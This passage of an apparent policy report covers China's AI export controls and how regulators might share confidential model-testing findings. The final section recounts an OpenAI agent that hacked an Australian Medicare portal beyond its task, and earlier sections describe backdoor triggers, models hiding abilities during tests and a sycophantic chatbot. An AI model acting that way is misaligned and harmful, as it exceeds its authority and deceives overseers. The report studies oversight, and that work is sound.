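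ByteDance offered a fuller inspection scheme in 2022, again with Oracle as the inspector, but the US government found it inadequate. The Justice Department later told a court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. An inspector would also have to catch every later change, even one as small as adjusting the weight on watch time in the video recommender described earlier.

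In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it banned, and barred the new owner from working with ByteDance to run the recommendation algorithm. The Chinese commerce ministry had already said that a sale would involve exporting technology and would need its approval. Chinese officials could therefore refuse to let a buyer have the algorithm, even though American law required ByteDance to give up control of it in the United States.

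The American and Chinese governments settled their dispute over TikTok's algorithm with a licence. Under the deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance keeps the original algorithm and just under 20 per cent of a new American joint venture. The venture uses a licensed copy, retrains it on American users' data and keeps it in Oracle's cloud. Some members of Congress questioned whether a licence from ByteDance complied with the 2024 law.

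Both governments were fighting over the kind of design decision Huq had in mind. But China restricted the export of the algorithm to anyone, not its disclosure to American officials in particular, and eventually let an American company hold a copy.

### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26.

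In the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, Rong Zhihui (2026) describes the criteria for models and agents. The table also includes two cybersecurity items that the ministry has mentioned.

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide a service | Trained on "important data", or meeting any one of three tests: at least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten |
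| Agents | High-performance agents used mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Able, for example, to break a task into 20 or more steps, coordinate 60 or more agents, or use 200 or more outside tools, at set rates of accuracy |
| Cybersecurity | AI that writes and alters malicious code | AI that helps find software flaws |

"Core data" and "important data" are legal categories for information that matters to national security or the economy, and core data is the more sensitive of the two.

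The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations also appears in California's SB 53. A model of that size can therefore require disclosure in California and an export licence in China. The top-ten test is less predictable, because a competitor's release can change which models are in the top ten.

The ordinary licensing procedure was designed for commercial deals. Officials have 30 working days to review the initial application, and the exporter may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign side until officials give preliminary approval. The exporter then signs a contract and applies for the licence.

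These licensing rules will apply to the new items only when the ministries adopt a final list. The public could comment until 15 November, and China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on 2 November. In the meantime, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The duty took effect on the day of the announcement and covers exports already under way. It applies when:

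1. a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
2. a company licenses technology in China for use abroad;
3. the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity; or
4. the ministry specifically tells a company to register.

The company has to name the recipient and describe the technology, its purpose, its destination and its expected price. It must decide for itself whether it has to register. Registration gives officials advance notice, but the announcement does not require the company to wait for their approval.

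DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, registered within a week. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that both had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also assured AI companies that they could continue their commercial plans "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

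### What companies could still send abroad

The ministry's test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026) published its answers to questions about the draft, which apply the test to most of the ways a Chinese model reaches foreign users:

| How the restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or other online service | Not an export of the model |
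| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, but eligible for automatic licensing |
| On a foreign customer's servers | An export that would normally need a full licence |
| As a new open-source release | An export, but eligible for automatic licensing |
| As technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

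The ministry promises to issue automatic licences almost as soon as companies apply. These licences would also be available for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, would get extra help with exports for training, shared technology and joint rule-making. The ministry did not mention answers to a foreign regulator among the cases that qualify for easier treatment.

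China does not treat answering a foreigner's prompt as exporting the model, whereas the US government did in June 2026. The draft would not stop a foreign safety institute from putting thousands of test questions to a Chinese model through an API, but the institute would have more trouble obtaining a copy of an unpublished model to run on its own computers.

### Beijing's reasons and other explanations

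The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Its main argument for restricting AI is safety. It says terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack power grids or defence systems, and that restrictions would help keep AI under human control. It also wants to encourage open-source development, which is why the licences are easy to get.

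Safety explains the cybersecurity items well but the top-ten test poorly, because the number of better models affects a model's value to a competitor but not its ability to help an attacker. Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) were more open about the competitive motive. They said that China used to import technology and now exports it too, so it needs to prevent the loss of core technologies. China has used the catalogue this way before. When the ministries added battery manufacturing in July 2025, CSET, in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), interpreted the change as a sign that China believed it led the world in that field.

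Foreign observers mostly saw the draft as part of the rivalry with the United States. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia linked it to growing fragmentation in trade, investment and access to technology, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026). Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought the draft showed how fragile the US-China trade truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate. But Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out that most export controls are not bans. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) summarises both views.

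Rong points to the case of Manus as a more specific explanation. Manus is a Chinese company whose AI agent attracted wide attention in 2025. It moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent. The registration duty fits this case well because it covers sales, licences and foreign takeovers.

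Officials had considered going further. In July the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about limits on technology transfers, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The talks included restrictions on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft does not restrict online access, which lets Chinese developers keep their foreign customers.

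Beijing seems to have been thinking about buyers, competitors and attackers. None of these explanations involves keeping information from foreign regulators, but the limits could still affect regulators.

### A European request to a Chinese developer

Suppose Songhe, an invented Beijing developer, has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and sells access to it in the EU through an API. It has not published the weights, and it keeps all its records in Beijing. The EU's AI Office formally asks how Songhe trained the model, what it trained the model to optimise and why. The AI Office did send requests to Chinese companies in 2026, though it is not known whether any of those requests included these questions.

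The interim registration duty probably does not apply to Songhe, because it is not selling or licensing its technology or coming under foreign control. It would therefore have to register only if the ministry told it to.

If the draft became final, the export catalogue would be a more serious obstacle, because the model is above the limit of 2 trillion parameters. A detailed account of how to train the model could count as restricted technology, and sending it to Brussels would take it out of China. Songhe could reply that Chinese regulations define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The AI Office is not buying anything and gets no right to use the method. Officials could answer that Songhe is handing over the method to do business in Europe, which makes the transfer part of trade. Nobody is known to have tested either argument.

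The model's training objective is easier to send abroad. Suppose Songhe trained the model to maximise a score that combines users' ratings with success on programming tasks. A sentence saying so would not let anyone rebuild the model, so it would probably not count as technology. An explanation of why Songhe chose that score is harder to classify, because it might describe experiments that a competitor would otherwise have to repeat.

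Article 36 of the Data Security Law, the blocking rule discussed earlier, is the clearest obstacle. It covers any data stored in China, so it applies whether the file contains advanced technology or a single sentence about ratings. The main doubt is whether the AI Office is a "law-enforcement" body. It probably is, because the Chinese term normally includes administrative agencies and the AI Office can investigate companies and fine them. Songhe would therefore probably need approval for the whole file. The law does not say which Chinese authority would decide on a request from an AI regulator, or how long the decision would take.

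The state-secrets law would matter less to an ordinary commercial developer. It forbids sending classified material abroad without approval, and Songhe's training records are not classified just because they are valuable. But if Songhe had built part of the model for the armed forces or trained it on classified documents, some of the file could be classified too. Chinese officials decide what is classified, and the company might not be able to tell the AI Office why a page was missing.

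| Chinese rule | Would Songhe need approval to answer? |
|---|---|
| Interim registration | No; it might have to register if the ministry told it to |
| Export catalogue, if the draft becomes final | Uncertain for training methods; probably not for the objective |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Very probably, for everything stored in China |
| State-secrets law | Only for classified material |

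If the Chinese authorities approve, the two sets of rules diverge but do not conflict. If they refuse, the rules conflict, because the AI Office can fine Songhe for not answering and China can punish it for answering.

European courts may not accept Chinese law as an excuse. In 2024, EU subsidy investigators wanted emails that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, stored in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over would force it to break Chinese law, but the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand.

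China has since become more willing to object. On 19 August 2026 its Justice Ministry found that the EU's cross-border methods in a subsidy investigation of the retailer JD.com were improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to the weekly bulletin of a Shenzhen city trade centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026). The finding did not concern AI, but a similar one about the AI Office would make it much harder for Songhe to answer, even if the company wanted to.

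Without Songhe's file, the AI Office could still test the model through the API, which the draft does not rule out. If Songhe had a European subsidiary that held its own test records, Article 36 would not cover them, because they would not be stored in China. But tests are a poor way to discover a model's objective, and the people who chose it are in Beijing. Chinese law would therefore leave the AI Office better able to find out how the model behaves than why Songhe built it that way.

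### If the weights are public

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which removes much of the problem. According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. The controls would cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, but not the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks among the world's top ten. It would also be outside the controls, because DeepSeek has published the full weights.

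If Songhe did the same, the AI Office could test the model with its safeguards removed, without help from Songhe or permission from Beijing.

But the exemption covers only what the developer has published, so a file on the objective, the rejected alternatives and the training methods could still need approval under the catalogue and Article 36. Songhe would still have to supply that file under the EU's AI Act, because a model this large would almost certainly fall outside the Act's open-source exemption.

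Songhe could also publish its training code and an explanation of its choices. Under the draft, it could probably get an automatic licence for an open-source release, and the AI Office could then read the material. Publishing might therefore be easier for Songhe than sharing the information with one regulator in confidence. However, few companies would give their competitors that much information just to answer the AI Office.

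### An express ban that predates the forecast

Of these rules, only Article 36 expressly restricts disclosure to foreign authorities. It is not specific to AI, it allows disclosure with approval, and it was in force more than two years before Huq's forecast. But its wording is broad enough to cover an AI developer's technical file, so for information stored in China it already does most of what he predicted.

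The export catalogue and the state-secrets law can have the same effect without mentioning regulators, because they control what leaves the country regardless of who receives it. The October draft would make such an indirect ban more likely for the largest closed models, since a developer could need approval under two laws instead of one.

China is not known to have used any of these rules to stop a developer from answering the AI Office. The Chinese companies that received the office's requests may have replied in full, replied with Beijing's approval or not replied at all. The Commission made a similar request in 2024, when it asked TikTok for details of how its recommender chose videos. Beijing did not publicly object, although personalised recommendation technology had been on China's restricted list since 2020.

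## How regulators can share confidential findings

A regulator that cannot get information from a foreign developer may be able to get it from another government. If the EU's AI Office found a danger in a developer's technical file, for example, it could warn Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) even if the developer would not. How much it could share would depend on the secrecy rules that bind its officials.

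### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the AI Act to keep what they learn confidential. Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* lists the Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems and any other person involved. That last group would include an outside expert who tests a model for the AI Office. All of them must protect intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security, court and administrative proceedings, and classified information to what they must protect. The same duty covers the technical files on general-purpose models.

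Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects the developer, but it may leave the AI Office with nothing to share if a foreign regulator asks a few years later.

The fifth paragraph, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU "where necessary". They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate protection, and the exchange must respect relevant international and trade agreements. The paragraph does not require the developer's consent or oblige the EU to share anything. A country whose freedom-of-information law could force it to publish the information might not qualify.

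No confidentiality arrangement of this kind for AI was known by early December 2026. The AI Office has had a cooperation agreement with Singapore's AI safety institute since November 2024. According to Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024), the agreement covers information exchange, joint testing, shared tools and standards. These activities don't necessarily involve a company's secrets.

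Britain has made similar agreements. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers information on frontier risks and possible coordinated tests. A month later, Britain and Norway agreed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which also covers AI security.

An arrangement between Britain and the EU could be more useful, because AISI often sees models before release and the AI Office can demand developers' files. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposed ways for the two to cooperate. A digital partnership proposed in November 2026 would include AI, according to *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026), and might be a chance to negotiate confidentiality terms.

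### The network of AI safety institutes

Government testers cooperate mostly through a network founded in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member.

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names, some members blocked a proposal to rename the network, as Yoo reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025). The members agreed to a new name in December 2025, when the UK government announced that the group would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

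The members have published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the next exercise, which examined how well models' safeguards worked in languages such as Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cyberattacks. Singapore's strand used 158 tasks. The institutes adapted 148 of them from public datasets, and Kenya wrote the other ten. Members translated the tasks into eight languages, Singapore ran the main tests, and people in the participating institutes checked the results using a marking guide. The report calls the models "Model A", "Model B"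 and so on. According to the report, the exercise was mainly about how to test agents rather than how they scored.

Some of the findings could save other testers money but would not help a competitor build a model. In the cyberattack strand, doubling the amount of text an agent could process in each attempt hardly improved its success rate. Running each task ten times instead of five did little to make the results more certain.

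*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers what each member did in the three exercises. Adan and colleagues report that the United States took no part in the third, and they found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. Kenya wrote tasks and translated and marked answers, but it is unclear whether it could have repeated the tests on its own. Automated marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to spot the errors had little control over the marking system. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may leave out some members' work, and that Canada may have chosen its role.

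Nothing in these reports suggests that members exchanged developers' secrets. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, explains why the British and American institutes might hold back. She recommends asking whether a piece of information is proprietary, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or misuse one. This produces three groups:

- **Share by default:** testing standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents.
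- **Decide case by case:** detailed testing methods, and test results once the model is on the market.
- **Withhold from the network:** results before release, access to unreleased models, and weights or training secrets. An institute might still share these with a single trusted ally.

The published exercises mostly stayed within the first group. AISI has a particular reason for caution because it relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). If AISI passed a company's results to nine other members without permission, the company could refuse to submit its next model.

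Canada's institute goes a little further in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which suggests that testers could securely send their methods of getting round a model's safeguards to the developer or to members of the network without making them public. This is advice, so it does not create a legal right to the information or a penalty for leaking it.

### What delegates asked for in Seoul

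The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to best practice, which explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to perform as well as it can.

*US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the American restrictions on Anthropic's models, lifted shortly before the meeting, had unsettled the other institutes. Delegates asked for access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again. Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's institute, also said that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

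The delegates appear to have asked for warning of government decisions rather than for companies' design secrets. If so, the United States could have granted much of the request without asking a developer's permission or signing a trade-secret agreement. The remaining obstacle would be any unwillingness to share. In February, NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes the American testing centre, had said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

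### Trade secrets between medicines regulators

American and European medicines regulators had a similar problem and solved it with a change in the law. Both inspect drug factories, and their reports can describe manufacturing methods that competitors would like to copy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began exchanging confidential information with European regulators in 2003. But American law generally prohibited the FDA from revealing trade secrets to a foreign government without the company's consent, so it had to remove them from the reports it shared.

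In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections under certain conditions:

1. The head of the FDA must certify that the foreign government has the legal authority and demonstrated ability to protect trade secrets.
2. The foreign government must promise in writing not to disclose the information without the company's permission, except in certain public health emergencies.
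3. The FDA must have reason to believe that the foreign government could have obtained the information itself.
4. The foreign government may use the information only for civil regulation.

The FDA signed a confidentiality commitment with the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency in August 2017, which allowed it to send them full inspection reports. By July 2019 it had accepted the inspection systems of every EU member state.

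The FDA and European regulators wanted to stop duplicating each other's factory inspections. If European inspectors had just visited a plant in Ireland, the FDA could rely on their report and send its own inspectors to a riskier plant elsewhere. Companies also had fewer inspections to prepare for.

AI regulators have part of this incentive. The American, British and European bodies may all want to test the same model, and sharing results would save scarce staff time and spare the developer some repeated work. But AI developers can refuse testing by AISI and the American testing centre, so they could punish either body for sharing results by refusing the next test. A drug company can't do this to the FDA, because it has to accept inspections to sell its products.

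The condition that the recipient could have obtained the information itself would also be a problem. The AI Office would meet it because it can demand the technical file, but Britain's AISI would not. An American law copied from the medicines rule might therefore allow full sharing with the AI Office but not with AISI, although Britain is the closer intelligence ally. A law for AI would need a different condition, perhaps that the recipient has a public duty to test models and will not pass on what it learns.

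A leaked manufacturing process mainly harms the company that owns it, but a leaked training method could also strengthen a rival country's armed forces. Governments would therefore probably choose their partners more carefully than the FDA did, and might withhold some information from all of them.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

China's dispute with the United States over company audits is closer to the conflict a Chinese AI developer might face. Since 2002, American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Inspectors need to read the firms' working papers, which record how the auditors checked a company's accounts.

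China refused to give the inspectors full access. Its 2009 rules required auditors to keep these papers in China, and officials argued that the papers might contain state secrets. From March 2020, a revised securities law also barred anyone from sending documents about securities business out of the country without official approval. A 2013 agreement was supposed to help American investigators obtain papers in particular cases, but it produced little. A Chinese auditor could therefore break American law by withholding its papers or Chinese law by handing them over.

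The United States eventually threatened to exclude about 200 Chinese companies from its stock markets. In 2020 the coffee chain Luckin admitted that it had invented hundreds of millions of dollars of sales, and Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act later that year. Under the Act, the United States would ban trading in a company's shares if inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row.

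In August 2022 the two countries signed an agreement that let the board choose which audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview the auditors' staff. Inspectors could read but not copy some sensitive details, such as personal information. More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced it had gained full access for the first time. It found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined, which suggests the missing information had mattered to investors.

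Two weeks before the agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Many observers thought Beijing wanted to keep the companies' papers away from American inspectors. Their departure protected the most sensitive papers and made it easier for China to compromise on the rest.

The EU could try similar pressure with the AI Act's fines and market bans. If a Chinese company earned enough in Europe, Beijing might let AI Office officials read its training file in Hong Kong without taking copies. But many Chinese developers publish their weights, so Europeans could keep using a banned model. The file is also more valuable than audit papers, because the training method may be what China wants to protect.

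The threat would be even harder to use against the United States, because European businesses rely on American models and Washington could retaliate with tariffs. European regulators lack the advantage over American developers that the United States had over China in the audit dispute, when China stood to lose much more than the United States if Chinese companies left the exchanges.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

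Regulators do not always need to exchange information that requires such agreements. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported RUSI paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), sets out three levels of access to a closed model. The paper is about private evaluators rather than governments, but the levels also apply to official testers.

With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and sees only its answers and basic documentation. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and may let the tester train the model further. White-box access reveals everything, including the weights, the training data and the reasons for the design.

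Each level can produce a finding that another government could use without learning the design:

| Access | Finding that could go abroad | Details to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model carried out a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts | Working attack code and prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| Grey-box | A little extra training removed the safeguards | The training examples and settings |
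| White-box | The model has a hidden trigger that makes it disobey its developer | The trigger, and how the weights produce the behaviour |

These examples are invented, but they show that a tester's level of access does not determine how much their report reveals. A tester who has examined the weights can write a one-sentence report that reveals nothing about them, while a black-box tester who publishes a successful prompt could help thousands of people misuse the model.

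Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for "capability reconstruction", meaning that someone learns enough to build a similar model, and access to test data and results as a medium risk. Test results are therefore safer to share than training methods, but a competitor may still learn from them which research is worth pursuing, or an attacker where to look for weaknesses. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, likewise sorts biological findings into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that should stay private.

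A result also needs enough detail to be useful. ISED recommends giving the purpose of the test, the method, the version and settings of the model, and the uncertainty. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its success rate on similar questions probably lies between 74 and 89 per cent, so a second model that scores 87 is not clearly better. A foreign regulator who received only the two scores might assume that the second model is better.

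### A warning about Tallow's chatbot

Suppose the AI Office reads the file from Tallow, the invented Canadian company, and worries that the company's chatbot flatters users. The office tests the public version with 100 false statements, and the chatbot agrees with 30 of them. The office can send this result to AISI without an Article 78 arrangement if the message contains nothing that Tallow supplied in confidence. AISI can then repeat the test.

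According to the file, 20 per cent of the model's training score also depended on whether users came back the next day. That is a design secret, so the office would need a confidentiality arrangement to pass it on. Without that information, AISI would know that the chatbot flatters people but not why. If Tallow then taught the model to reject those 100 statements, AISI might think the company had solved the problem, even though the training score still rewarded flattery in other conversations.

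### Testing without showing the model or the questions

A regulator can also run a test for another country and return only the result. If AISI sent its questions to the AI Office, the office could put them to Tallow's model and report the score. AISI would never see the file, but it would have to share its questions with the office. If the questions reached Tallow, the company could train the model to answer them, and the test would no longer measure much.

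*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers need privacy as much as developers do, and that existing methods protect the testers poorly. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. A test would work roughly like this:

1. The chip proves to both sides which program it will run.
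2. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the regulator does the same with its questions.
3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and marks the answers.
4. It releases only the result that both sides agreed to reveal, such as the number of dangerous answers.

Hurel and colleagues list secure enclaves as one way to protect model weights during a test. Both sides would still have to trust the chip's maker and check the program for flaws. Releasing a result from an enclave in Beijing would still require Chinese approval, because the result would probably count as data stored in China. But officials might approve the release of one number more readily than a training file.

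### What a model's answers cannot show

Some dangers are hard to find by looking only at a model's answers. Suppose a saboteur has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains one phrase out of a million possible ones. A black-box tester who tries 10,000 of them at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Someone with access to the training data might find the examples that taught the model this behaviour.

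Hurel and colleagues also warn that testers choose their questions from a limited point of view and may misunderstand what caused an answer if they do not know how the developer built the model. This matters most when a regulator must judge whether a model is hiding its aims or whether the developer has removed the cause of a fault. More black-box questions may help, but they cannot replace the missing information.

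A government with white-box access could tell another that it had found no hidden trigger, without revealing design secrets. The recipient would have to trust the sender's competence and honesty, because it could not repeat the inspection. The EU might accept such an assurance from Britain, but American officials would have much less reason to accept one from Beijing about a Chinese model, especially if Beijing had an interest in the model's success.

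## Effects on coordinated safety governance

A sharing ban would damage some kinds of cooperation between governments much more than others, because governments need different information for different tasks. The table lists five of these tasks. Design information here means a developer's objectives, training data, architecture and training methods.

| Task | Are test results enough? | When governments need design information |
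|---|---|---|
| Finding a danger | Often | To find hidden faults and decide what to test |
| Comparing test results | Mostly, if each tester explains its method | To check whether a model had already seen the questions |
| Warning others | Usually | To judge whether other models have the same fault |
| Agreeing on limits | Yes, for limits on what a model can do | For limits on how developers train models |
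| Checking that developers keep to the limits | Only partly | For any limit on training, or if a model may behave differently during tests |

### What each task requires

Testers can find many dangers by questioning a model, as the AI Office did with Tallow's flattering chatbot. Information about the model's design helps them choose the questions and may reveal faults that rarely affect the answers.

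Scores alone are not enough to compare results from different tests. If one model scores 60 per cent on a British test and another scores 80 per cent on a Japanese test, the Japanese questions may be easier, or the second model may have learned the answers from its training material. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that a model that has memorised a public test may do worse on similar questions. Training records could show whether a model had seen the answers. Testers can also keep their questions private, but this makes it harder for foreign colleagues to judge the test.

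A warning usually needs the least information: what happened, which systems it affected and how to protect them. The recipient needs to know about the model's design only to work out whether other models might do the same.

Governments can agree on some limits using test results alone. They might decide that no developer may release a model that completes a simulated attack on a company network in more than one in ten attempts, unless the model blocks such requests. They may agree on aims more easily than on numbers. In 2024 Huq himself saw "a surprising degree of convergence" between American, European and Chinese rules, all meant to prevent misuse without restraining innovation. But leading developers still set their own thresholds for withholding a model, and the UN panel found no standard tests or outside verification for those thresholds.

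Checking that developers keep to a limit is the hardest task. If governments agreed to tell one another before anyone trained a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, they would need the developer's records or information about its computers to check compliance, because a model's answers do not show how much computing was used to train it. A limit on abilities is also difficult to check if the model can recognise a test. The panel reports that a model might then hide a dangerous ability, either on someone's instructions or by itself. Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access.

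Any serious limit on AI training would have to include the United States and China, since institutions in the two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, by the panel's figures. The two countries also have the most reason to hide design information from each other. A ban on sharing that information between them would therefore do the most damage to efforts to check compliance with training limits. The two governments have no known agreement that limits how their companies train models, so for now a ban would hinder possible future checks rather than existing ones.

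### Three regulators and one flaw

An example with invented numbers gives an idea of what sharing findings is worth. Regulators in countries A, B and C test the same model, which has a serious flaw. Each has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Their tests are independent, so one regulator's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. The chance that all three miss the flaw is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent

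If the three regulators share their findings, they all learn of the flaw whenever any of them finds it, so each has an 87.5 per cent chance of knowing about it. If they do not share, each has only a 50 per cent chance. The chance that at least one knows is still 87.5 per cent, but the chance that all three know is just 12.5 per cent. In 75 per cent of cases, one or two regulators know about the flaw and the rest do not.

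The gain disappears if all three run the same test and it always gives the same result. They then all find the flaw or all miss it, so sharing leaves each with the same 50 per cent chance of finding it.

A sharing ban could also reduce a regulator's chance of finding the flaw. Suppose the developer is in A, which forbids it to send its technical file abroad, and that without the file, B's and C's chances of finding the flaw each fall to 30 per cent.

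| Situation | A's chance of knowing | B's and C's chance of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares findings | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone shares; independent tests | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Everyone shares; same test | 50% | 50% |
| A receives findings but shares none; independent tests | 87.5% | 75% |
| B and C respond by telling A nothing | 50% | 75% |
| B and C lack the file; nobody shares findings | 50% | 30% |
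| B and C lack the file; everyone shares findings | 75.5% | 75.5% |

With these numbers, B and C do better with A's findings but no file (75.5 per cent) than with the file but no findings from anyone else (50 per cent). A government that will not let design secrets leave the country can therefore make up for much of the harm by sharing what its own testers find. It might not do so because, as the fourth row shows, a country that receives findings and shares none is no worse off until the others stop sharing theirs with it.

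Sharing results also spreads false alarms, which the table leaves out. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, three regulators who share every result will hear at least one about 14 per cent of the time. They need enough detail about each other's methods to check whether an alarm is real.

In practice, tests are only partly independent. The institutes in the international testing network adapted most of the tasks for one of their joint exercises from public datasets, so their tests probably share some blind spots. Using the same tasks makes results easier to compare, but different tasks are more likely to reveal something new. Countries without large AI companies can help with this, since their testers might find flaws that testers in London and Washington miss. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of another UN panel paper from November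 2026, people can get round safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, and tests written with native speakers let countries check this for themselves.

Governments have often kept their findings from testing AI models to themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had tested over 30 leading models since November 2023 and had until then shared its results mainly within government channels and with AI companies. It has published more since.

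### Three months to warn Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the prime minister's office heard about it 92 days later. There are no reports that a law or official order stopped OpenAI from telling Australia sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

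OpenAI had given the agent a task about medical spending. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

| Delay | Dates | Length |
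|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It then emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute only on 19 September.

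Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also described the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

Each delay had a different cause. Better monitoring might have shortened the longest one, but a disclosure law could not have made OpenAI report a breach it had not yet noticed. A 15-day reporting limit like California's, counted from 12 August, would have shortened the next by requiring OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Australia's AI Safety Institute might have heard on the first day if OpenAI had known whom to contact, or if the agency had passed the message on at once.

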